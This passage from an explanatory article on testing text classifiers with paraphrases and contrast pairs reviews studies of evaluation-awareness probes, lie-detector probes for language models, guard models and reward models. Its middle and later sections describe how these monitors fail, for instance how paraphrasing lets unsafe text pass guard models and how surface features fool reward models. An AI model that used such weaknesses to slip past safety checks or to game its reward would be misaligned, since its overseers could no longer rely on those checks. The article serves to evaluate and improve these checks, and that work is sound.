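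The models scored lower on the edited examples in all ten collections, by up to about 25 points. On movie reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the collections, and nobody answered examples they had written. On movie reviews, the researchers scored 94.3% before editing and 93.9% after, so BERT's drop was not simply due to the task becoming harder. But in one reading-comprehension collection, the researchers' scores fell by nearly 7 points.

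Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. BERT's consistency was 77.8% on the movie reviews, where each set had one original and one edited version. If its 93.8% accuracy also holds for these originals, it made about 0.062 errors per pair on the originals and 0.158 on the edited versions, or 0.22 in total. It failed on 22.2% of pairs, so it made about one error per failed pair. Because there are only two labels and the two reviews in a pair have opposite correct labels, BERT must have given both reviews the same label in nearly all of the failed pairs.

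Some edits may still let a classifier pass by using a shortcut. One edit made a negative review positive partly by replacing "promising" with "perfect" and "copious" with "hilarious", so a classifier that only counts positive words might pass. A test for word counting would have to keep the same opinion words and change what the reviewer says about them.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can reveal a fault but can't confirm that a model has none, because nobody can write every possible edit. These older results are also weak evidence about current models. HANS, PAWS and the contrast sets have been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them. The shop would do better to write its own pairs and keep them private.

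### Ignoring changes that matter

Excessive invariance, the opposite of being too sensitive to wording, occurs when a classifier keeps its label even though an edit has changed the correct one. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) described the problem in image classifiers, where researchers could change what almost any image showed without changing the network's activations. Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training image classifiers to resist small, harmless changes could make the problem worse.

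Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the same trade-off in text. They trained classifiers on MNLI with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms during training. They then searched for synonym replacements that changed the classifier's prediction, and for replacements of one word with its antonym that left the prediction the same. For example, BERT judged "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" to be a duplicate of a similar question, and still did so with 97.6% confidence after "sameness" replaced "difference".

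The table shows the results for BERT on MNLI. The last row is for a training method that Chen and colleagues designed to keep the model's representation of a text close to that of its synonym version and far from that of its antonym version.

| Training | Accuracy | Synonym search succeeds | Antonym search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Random synonyms (SAFER) | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
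| Synonyms and antonyms | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

A tester who ran only the synonym search would choose SAFER, even though it made BERT more likely to ignore a reversal of meaning. Accuracy wouldn't help the tester choose, because it differed by less than one point among the three methods. For RoBERTa, SAFER reduced the synonym search's success rate from 31% to 10% but raised the antonym search's from 56% to 67%.

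One explanation is that a model's measure of similarity doesn't match similarity of meaning. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings can be close together, while a valid synonym may be farther away. Training a classifier to give the same output for nearby words can therefore make it give the same output for some opposites.

The exact success rates are less reliable than the comparison. Chen and colleagues point out that replacing a word with its antonym doesn't always change the correct label. For example, someone who says the weather is great and suggests going out for some fun wants outdoor activities, and that is still true if "great" becomes "bad". The third method also had an advantage in the antonym test because it was trained on the same kind of edit.

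The shop should therefore report its paraphrase and contrast results together. If it adds "money back" to the keyword rule, the new rule flags both "I want a refund" and "I want my money back", so it passes a paraphrase test with these two messages. But it also wrongly flags "I don't want a refund". The shop can group each original with its paraphrase and contrast message, then count the groups in which the classifier labels all three correctly. The new rule fails on this group, as does a classifier that never flags anything. The shop still needs to report the separate rates, because the combined score doesn't show which kind of message caused the failures.

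### Separating format from purpose

When two features nearly always occur together in the data, the tester can create the missing combinations. This is called a crossed design. For the shop, it means collecting four groups of messages: refund requests with and without the form's layout, and other messages with and without it.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used this method on a probe for evaluation awareness. Researchers usually train such probes to separate exam-style questions from ordinary user requests. The two differ in purpose, but they also differ in format, and the probe can learn either difference. Devbunova created four groups:

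- **Tests in exam format:** questions from standard benchmarks, many of them multiple-choice.
- **Tests in free form:** opening lines of conversations from a collection that tests dialogue reasoning.
- **Ordinary use in free form:** requests that real users had sent to a chatbot.
- **Ordinary use in exam format:** user requests that another language model had rewritten as exam questions.

Devbunova trained a standard probe on only the first and third groups, choosing user requests with about the same range of lengths as the exam questions. Devbunova trained a second, paired probe on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the percentage of each group that each probe labelled as tests.

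| Probe | Test, exam format | Test, free form | Ordinary use, free form | Ordinary use, exam format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The effect of format is the change across a row, where the purpose stays the same. For the standard probe, exam format raised the rate from 0.0% to 98.8% for tests and from 0.0% to 94.5% for ordinary use, an average of 96.7 points. The effect of purpose was 98.8 − 94.5 = 4.3 points in exam format and zero in free form, an average of 2.2 points. For the paired probe, the average effect was 95.7 points for purpose and 2.9 points for format.

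Devbunova also had the user requests rewritten in a formal, academic tone without the exam format. The standard probe labelled about 0% of them as tests, the same as before the rewrite. A paraphrase test that changed only the tone would therefore have found almost no flips, and the probe would have passed.

Some exam-style rewrites included an answer, unlike real exam questions, and this initially hid part of the format effect. The standard probe labelled 55% to 70% of the rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterward.

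The study used only one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and only linear probes, which take a weighted sum of activations. It also used substitutes for some of the groups. The opening line of a conversation contains no obvious sign that it comes from a test, so the paired probe may have scored perfectly on that group by learning to recognize the collection the lines came from. It could also have recognized the style of the model that rewrote the user requests. The test examples came from the same four groups as the training examples, so the test couldn't reveal such shortcuts. The 7.2% result shows that the paired probe no longer follows exam format, but not that it detects evaluation.

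The rewriting that produced the 94.5% may have changed the most reasonable label as well as the format. A user request rewritten as a question with four options looks like a test, and a person might label it as one. But the standard probe also missed every test in free form, which is further evidence that it was relying on format.

### Rewording the texts that define a probe

Noël reworded the prompts used to build a probe, rather than the texts that the finished probe labels. The method subtracts a model's average activations on prompts that suggest ordinary use from its average activations on prompts that announce a test. The difference is a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

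Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same task. Directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Directions built from different pairs of wordings had a similarity of only 0.37.

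The choice of wording also changed whether larger models appeared more aware of being tested, a question on which earlier studies had disagreed. In four models from one family, Noël found correlations between model size and awareness score ranging from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair of wordings. The correlation was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Each result was repeatable, so an identical-seed replay wouldn't have revealed the effect of wording. Four models are very few for a correlation, but two other model families also showed both positive and negative correlations.

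Noël then tested how well a meaningless direction could score, using one published study's method but randomly swapping the labels of the prompts used to build the direction. Across four models and two prompt formats, the scores averaged between 70% and 116% of the published ones. They were this high partly because the published score came from whichever layer of the model separated the two classes best, regardless of which class scored higher. With two or three dozen layers to choose from, a meaningless direction can do well in one by luck. A tester who selects the best of many layers, thresholds or prompts should apply the same selection to a control with shuffled labels.

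These results concern the method of measurement. Noël doesn't claim that language models lack an internal representation of being tested.

### Making a cue point the wrong way

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes that are supposed to detect false statements from a language model's activations. They asked three models factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The models answered truthfully as the assistant and falsely in the role. They counted a role-played falsehood as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

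In this first test, only the false answers came with the instruction that assigned the role, so the instruction revealed the label. Most of the earlier probes reached AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. A second test removed this cue by placing both true and false answers after the same role instruction. The AUC of one probe, which uses the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33. The AUC of another, trained on conversations where the same instructions came with both true and false answers, barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90.

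An AUC of 0.33 is worse than guessing, so the probe must have relied on a cue that was misleading in this test. Placing both answers after the role instruction removed one cue but reversed others. The true answer now contradicted the instruction, and the model was less likely to write it.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested suspected cues one at a time by making each conflict with the truth. In the test for obedience, they asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is true but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but obeys it. The probe that had barely changed in the previous test scored 0.03, so it almost always rated the false but obedient answer as more truthful. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5. The exception scored 0.96 but was no better as a lie detector, since it had scored only 0.20 in the first test.

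Reversing a cue is more informative than removing it. A classifier with no useful information should score about 0.5, but one that follows the cue will score close to zero. The shop could reverse its cue by testing refund requests without the order line against other messages that have it.

The researchers also trained a new probe on data that included examples where the instructions required a false answer. It scored 0.98 in both role-play tests and 1.00 in all three tests of suspected cues. They note that the perfect scores are unsurprising, because they designed the new probe's training data to separate truth from those cues. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored nearly perfectly on all three cue tests but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same role instruction. It was probably responding to another cue that the three tests didn't cover.

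## Results on real classifiers, and attempts at repair

In their 2020 CheckList paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold as online services, along with BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on movie reviews. Their invariance tests made small edits to unlabelled tweets to airlines that shouldn't change the sentiment. An edit counted as a failure only if the label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1, so the flip rates were at least as high as the failure rates below.

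| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace neutral words, such as "the" with "our" | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Add a random web link or username | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Change a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |

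Microsoft's service had the fewest failures of the three services on every edit. Yet it mislabeled every sentence in a set of examples like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", where the correct label was positive or neutral. BERT mislabeled 84.8% of them, although it was 91.5% accurate on the ordinary test sentences that contained a negation. Neither the invariance tests nor ordinary accuracy would have revealed this fault.

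The researchers also tested BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that judge whether two questions are duplicates. Both were about 91% accurate. When the second question was a paraphrase of the first, such as the same question with "Do you think" in front, BERT failed to recognize the duplicate 69% of the time and RoBERTa failed 25% of the time.

The researchers spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's service to find out whether CheckList helps people who already test carefully. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it hadn't known about. In a second study, 18 people with experience in language processing had two hours to test the BERT duplicate-question classifier. Those without CheckList found an average of 2.2 serious bugs each. Those with its list of language skills to test found 5.5, and those who also had its templates for generating examples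 found 6.2. The participants rated the bugs themselves, but a new person's ratings gave nearly the same totals. The participants wrote only simple examples with known labels, so the second study didn't measure how useful invariance tests are.

### Scores and rankings of newer models

These classifiers are now of historical interest. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable tests on 23 language models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, using three collections of questions. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, is the closest to classification. In SQuAD, the model finds an answer in a passage. In AMEGA, it writes free-form answers about medical cases, and another model marks them out of 50.

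The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B reword every question in two ways. One version replaced words with synonyms, and the other rearranged sentences, for example from active to passive. They then compared both the models' scores and their order on the leaderboard. To compare two orders, they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs.

The 23 models form 253 pairs. A τ of 0.98 means about three of those pairs switched order, and a τ of 0.87 means about 16 did.

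| Collection | Average drop, synonyms | Average drop, rearranged | τ, synonyms | τ, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Benchmarks with larger score drops generally had more stable rankings. MMLU had the largest drop but the most stable ranking, because most models dropped by a similar amount. All 18 models that scored above 60% on the original questions lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points when synonyms were substituted. On AMEGA the drops were small, but 12 of the 23 models had original scores between 34 and 38, so even tiny changes could reorder them. Some of that reordering may be noise, because the researchers report no replays of the unchanged questions, though they set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed.

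Kostić and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on surface words than on an understanding of grammar. One of their examples weakens this conclusion. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea about motives, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory. The synonym version changes this to "Ladder of necessities", and changes another option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". Even a student who knew the theory well might hesitate over the new wording. Kostić and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to keep technical terms, but the paper describes no human check that it did. If many questions lost their technical terms this way, that could explain why most models lost a similar number of points.

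On MMLU, scores dropped more for bigger models (the drop had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of model size), while on the other two collections bigger models tended to lose less. The MMLU result is partly because weak models' scores had little room to fall, as the smallest model scored only 13.3% on the original questions.

A model may also do better on original exam questions because it saw them in training. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* also found that most models scored lower on paraphrases, and it looked for signs of memorization in older collections, which have had more time to leak into training data. More models tended to lose accuracy on paraphrases of questions from older collections, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant. Memorization would matter less for the shop, because its customers' messages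 are mostly new to the model.

### Six guard models

A guard model is a classifier that judges whether a language model's input or output is safe. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models, two sizes each of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. Each gives a response a safety score from 0 to 1 and labels it safe if the score is at least 0.5.

The texts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about social groups. The researchers instructed a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to paraphrase each text while keeping its meaning and tone. They kept only the paraphrases that the same model then labeled equivalent to the original. They grouped the originals by score and measured the any-flip rate in each group.

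| Guard model | Confidently safe (0.75 or more) | Ambiguous | Confidently unsafe (up to 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1B | 0.80% | 76.92% | 75.00% |
| Llama Guard 8B | 0.25% | 83.33% | 50.00% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.77% | 48.58% | 35.71% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.06% | 23.55% | 60.00% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49% | 51.35% | 53.12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 50.00% | 38.90% |

High rates in the ambiguous group are unsurprising, since those scores are close to the threshold. Fewer than 1% of the confidently safe texts had a paraphrase that the model labelled unsafe, but 36% to 75% of the confidently unsafe texts had one that it labelled safe. Flips from unsafe to safe are the dangerous kind for a guard model because they let harmful text through.

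The paper doesn't give the number of texts in each group, but the percentages suggest that the unsafe groups were small. Five flips among 14 texts give 35.71%, and 17 among 32 give 53.12%. The values of 50.00%, 75.00% and 60.00% fit even smaller groups. Multiples of these counts would give the same percentages, but groups of several hundred texts would be unlikely to produce so many simple fractions. The safe groups must have been far larger. A rate of 0.06% requires at least about 1,500 texts, because even one flip among fewer would give a higher rate.

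If Granite Guardian 2B's rate came from 14 texts, its 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 65%. Even 13% is far above 0.77%, so the contrast is probably real. But the table can't reliably show which guard model is the most fragile on unsafe texts.

### Did the paraphrases keep their labels?

A more serious doubt is whether the paraphrases of unsafe texts were still unsafe. Bianchi and colleagues had already found fewer hateful tweets after automatic paraphrasing. A paraphraser that softens hostile language would produce this contrast, because some harmful texts would become milder and correctly get a new label, while harmless texts would stay harmless.

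Some published examples fit this explanation. In one, the original says that mentally disabled people should be kept away from society. The paraphrase, which recommends separating them "for their own protection", is still objectionable, but it is gentler and adds a reason. Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.26 to 0.87. In another, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which allows authorized people in, and the score rose from 0.21 to 0.90.

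Pinneri and Louizos tested Qwen's judgments of equivalence on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They counted a pair as equivalent if its rating was at least 4 out of 5. Only 64% of the pairs Qwen accepted met this standard. Requiring at least 98% confidence raised the figure to 92%, but Qwen then accepted just 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. The paper describes this stricter filter as optional and doesn't make clear which cutoff produced the test set.

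The 64% may understate the share of test paraphrases that were valid, because three quarters of the rated pairs were not equivalent, whereas most attempts at paraphrasing probably succeed. In the ratings test, Qwen accepted 57% of the equivalent pairs and about 10% of the others. If 80% of the paraphrases were valid and Qwen accepted valid and invalid ones at those same rates, about 96% of those it accepted would be valid. This estimate is probably too high, because many of the non-equivalent rated pairs were plainly different, while a bad paraphrase usually differs subtly from its original. Qwen also wrote these paraphrases, so it could miss the same change in meaning both when writing and when checking. Two texts can also have similar meanings without being equally harmful.

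The researchers also wrote and checked some paraphrases by hand, including a set of differently worded refusals. A refusal should be safe whatever its wording, and Llama Guard 8B usually scored these as safe. "Due to policy restrictions, I'm unable to answer that" had an average safety score of 0.979. But the score also depends on the user's prompt, and after at least one prompt this refusal scored 0.97 lower than the standard refusal. Qwen's paraphrase errors can't explain that drop, so it is good evidence that the guard model is sensitive to wording. It doesn't confirm the rates for unsafe texts, because the test covered only harmless refusals.

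### Training towards a shared target

Pinneri and Louizos then tried to repair the guard models by training them to give every wording in a paraphrase set the same score. Their method needs no human labels. For each set, the program calculates a target from the model's own scores, then adjusts the model to reduce

(|*p*₁ − target| + |*p*₂ − target| + … + |*p*ₙ − target|) ÷ *n*,

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the safety scores of the *n* wordings.

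The choice of target matters because the program doesn't know which scores are right. Suppose five wordings score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.39, so two high scores would pull the three low ones upward. The median is 0.20. The researchers also designed a "skew-aware" target, which depends on the side where the outlying scores lie:

1. Convert each score *p* to its log-odds, log[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)], which spreads out scores near 0 and 1.
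2. Compare the distances from the median to the upper and lower quartiles, the values that cut off the top and bottom quarters of the scores.
3. If the scores stretch further upward, use the 25th percentile as the target. If they stretch further downward, use the 75th. If they are roughly symmetrical, use a value slightly below the middle, such as the 40th percentile.

In the example, the scores are skewed upward, so the target is 0.15, and the rule moves the two unusually safe scores towards the unsafe majority. But if most wordings score 0.85 and one scores 0.10, the target is high, even if only the low score was correct. A model that misjudges most wordings of a harmful text can therefore learn to misjudge all of them.

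The mean target reduced flips the most in the ambiguous group. For the smaller models, the any-flip rate in that group fell to 3.2% on average, compared with 31.7% for the skew-aware target. But training on the mean pushed scores up so far that some models no longer put any text in the confidently unsafe group. Their accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate collection with human safety labels, also fell by about 1%. This is a mild form, in real models, of the problem with a classifier that always gives the same label. The median target reduced accuracy by a similar amount.

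The next table shows the results for the skew-aware target. The first two columns give any-flip rates for originals on each side of the threshold, before and after training.

| Guard model | Originals below 0.5 | Originals at 0.5 or above | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
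| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

Accuracy rose for five models and barely changed for the sixth. Unsafe labels became more stable in all six, but safe labels became less stable in five, and most of the texts were labeled safe. If 50 originals scored below 0.5 and 1,500 scored above it, both before and after training, the number of originals with a flip would rise from about 44 to 70 for ShieldGemma 2B.

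The paper's headline result, a 58% reduction, comes from averaging the rates in the three confidence groups. That average gives a group of perhaps 20 unsafe texts as much weight as one of 1,500 safe texts. ShieldGemma 2B had the largest reduction by this measure, 81%, but still got more than half of the BeaverTails labels wrong. An operator might accept more flips among safe texts to catch more harmful ones, but would need to know both rates to decide.

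Flip rates by confidence group can improve even when no label has changed. The researchers tried temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a constant to make the model less confident. With a constant of 5, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.64, which moves it from the safe group to the ambiguous one but leaves it on the same side of the threshold. For ShieldGemma 9B, the any-flip rate in the ambiguous group fell from 50% to 3% because many stable texts had joined the group, while the total number of flips stayed the same. Comparing the rates on each side of the threshold, as in the table above, avoids this problem.

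The gains in accuracy are encouraging, but they don't show that the models understand the texts better. The mean target pushed scores towards "safe" and lowered accuracy, while the skew-aware target leans towards "unsafe" and raised it. If the original models were labelling too many harmful responses as safe, some of the gain could come from the shift towards "unsafe". Contrast pairs would help to separate the effect of that shift from better understanding.

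### Styles that were not in the training data

Pinneri and Louizos tested whether the training had taught the models only the habits of one paraphraser. They had texts rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, a legal document, a melodrama and a pirate. The any-flip rate for confidently unsafe texts on these rewrites fell after training in all six models, including from 85% to 27% for Llama Guard 1B.

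The other groups had mixed results. Among ambiguous texts, the rate fell in five models and rose slightly in Granite Guardian 8B, from 69% to 72%. Among confidently safe texts, it rose in three of the six:

- Llama Guard 8B: from 6.5% to 10.0%
- Llama Guard 1B: from 13.3% to 17.0%
- Granite Guardian 8B: from 18.9% to 26.9%

The paper's claim that the robustness gains generalize to new styles is fair for unsafe texts but too strong for safe ones. In the untrained models, fewer than 1% of confidently safe texts flipped under ordinary paraphrases, but between 6% and 49% flipped under the new styles. A low flip rate on mild paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will handle stranger wording. The shop's customers may write in dialect, in legal language or through a translation program.

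### Reward models

A reward model scores how good a response to a prompt is. Developers use these scores to train language models, so a language model can learn to exploit whatever surface features raise the score. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on pairs of responses, one better than the other. They edited the prompts and responses in 28 ways and counted how often each model still scored the better response higher.

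The edits ranged from paraphrases and typos to deliberate distractions, and accuracy fell for all types of model. In one collection of mathematics problems, every correct solution had its final answer in a box and every wrong one had it under an "Answer" heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The best of the seven models with a dedicated scoring layer lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits.

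Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 newer configurations by rewording the prompt, which asked for a particular style, and leaving the responses unchanged. Each model ranked the same four responses under three equivalent prompts, and it counted as consistent only if all three rankings were identical.

| Reward model | Chose the better of two responses | Identical rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 58.0% |
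| Qwen3-235B, asked to write out a ranking | 69.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to write out a ranking | 67.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to score each response | 52.5% | 42.3% |

The first two models were almost equally accurate, but one was more than three times as consistent as the other. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more consistent but less accurate when it scored responses one at a time. The test is demanding because four responses can appear in 24 orders, and swapping the two worst responses counts as much as changing the winner. The test also doesn't separate the effect of wording from replay noise, which could be considerable when a model writes out a whole ranking.

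### Adding paraphrases, matching scores and averaging

Wu and colleagues compared two repairs, using paraphrases of the responses in their training data. With data augmentation, the program adds each paraphrase as another training example with the original's human score. With regularization, it adds a penalty whenever the original and its paraphrase get different scores. If *r* is the model's score for the original, *r*′ its score for the paraphrase and *s* the human score, the two methods minimize

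augmentation: (*r* − *s*)² + (*r*′ − *s*)²

regularization: (*r* − *s*)² + α(*r* − *r*′)²

with α set to 10. Unlike the guard models' training, both methods use human scores, which discourages the model from settling on a consistent but wrong answer. The table shows accuracy on the original pairs and then on the edited ones, averaged over all the edits.

| Type of task | Ordinary training | Augmentation | Regularization |
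|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Regularization roughly halved the drop on hard chat, from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that reduction came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the originals, and the rest came from a 3.6-point rise on the edited pairs. On safety, the drop shrank even though accuracy fell on both the originals and the edited pairs. The researchers acknowledge that a robust model can still be a poor one, and they prefer to measure quality by accuracy on the edited pairs. By that measure, regularization was the best method for three of the four task types, and ordinary training was best for safety.

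Training on paraphrases also helped with typos and other edits that weren't in the training data, but it helped less with some of the paraphrases themselves. With regularization, the accuracy lost to paraphrasing fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points on chat, but it barely changed on hard chat (6.6 to 6.4) and rose slightly on reasoning (4.9 to 5.5).

A third repair leaves the classifier unchanged and averages its scores for each incoming message and several paraphrases of it. The shop's earlier message scored 0.62 and its paraphrases scored 0.71, 0.66, 0.58, 0.47 and 0.44, for an average of 0.58. If the customer had used the wording that scores 0.44, the message would still be flagged, provided the software generated the same six versions. In practice the versions would differ somewhat, so the averages would vary too, though usually less than single scores. SAFER's vote over random synonyms works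 on the same principle.

Averaging requires six classifications and five paraphrases per message in this example. It can't correct an error that the classifier makes on every wording, and it adds new errors if the paraphraser changes the meaning. A paraphraser that softens abusive messages would move their average towards "safe", much as the mean target did in the guard models. The shop would also have to include the paraphraser in every replay.

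Augmentation is the sensible first repair for the shop, which already has labelled messages and can add checked paraphrases without changing how it trains the classifier. If the flip rate stays too high, regularization is worth trying, as long as the shop watches for a loss of accuracy.

### Retesting after a repair

A repaired classifier needs a new test, because the paraphrases that revealed the problem have often become training data. The retest should have four parts:

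1. **New texts.** Use messages that played no part in the training or in choosing its settings. Keep every paraphrase of a message on the same side of the split, or the classifier will have seen the test message in other words.
2. **New paraphrasers.** Include at least one language model that didn't write the training paraphrases, and some paraphrases by people. Wu and colleagues used the same model, Llama-3-70B, to write paraphrases for training and for testing. Pinneri and Louizos warn that their training and test paraphrases may share stylistic traces, and they recommend testing on human-written ones.
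3. **Contrast pairs.** Training on paraphrases may make the classifier ignore changes of meaning, as training on random synonyms did with BERT. Include meaning changes that weren't in the training data.
4. **Accuracy.** Measure it on unchanged texts, separately for each label, so that a drift towards one label is visible.

The old and new classifiers should take the same tests, with the same threshold and with replays of both. Suppose the shop trains its classifier on paraphrases from one language model and gets these results:

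| Test on new messages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, same paraphraser as in training | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Flip rate, paraphrases written by people | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Contrast pairs with at least one wrong label | 8% | 14% |
| Refund requests correctly flagged | 91% | 90% |

The first row alone would suggest that the repair removed three quarters of the problem. The second row suggests that the classifier mostly learned one paraphraser's style, and the third suggests that it now misses more changes of meaning. If these differences are too large to be explained by chance, the shop should keep the old classifier and try again, adding paraphrases from several sources and contrast pairs to the training data.

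If the shop tries ten repairs and picks the one with the lowest flip rate on the same 400 messages, that repair will probably look better than it is. The shop can use those 400 messages to choose a repair, then test it on a second set of messages that it hasn't used before.
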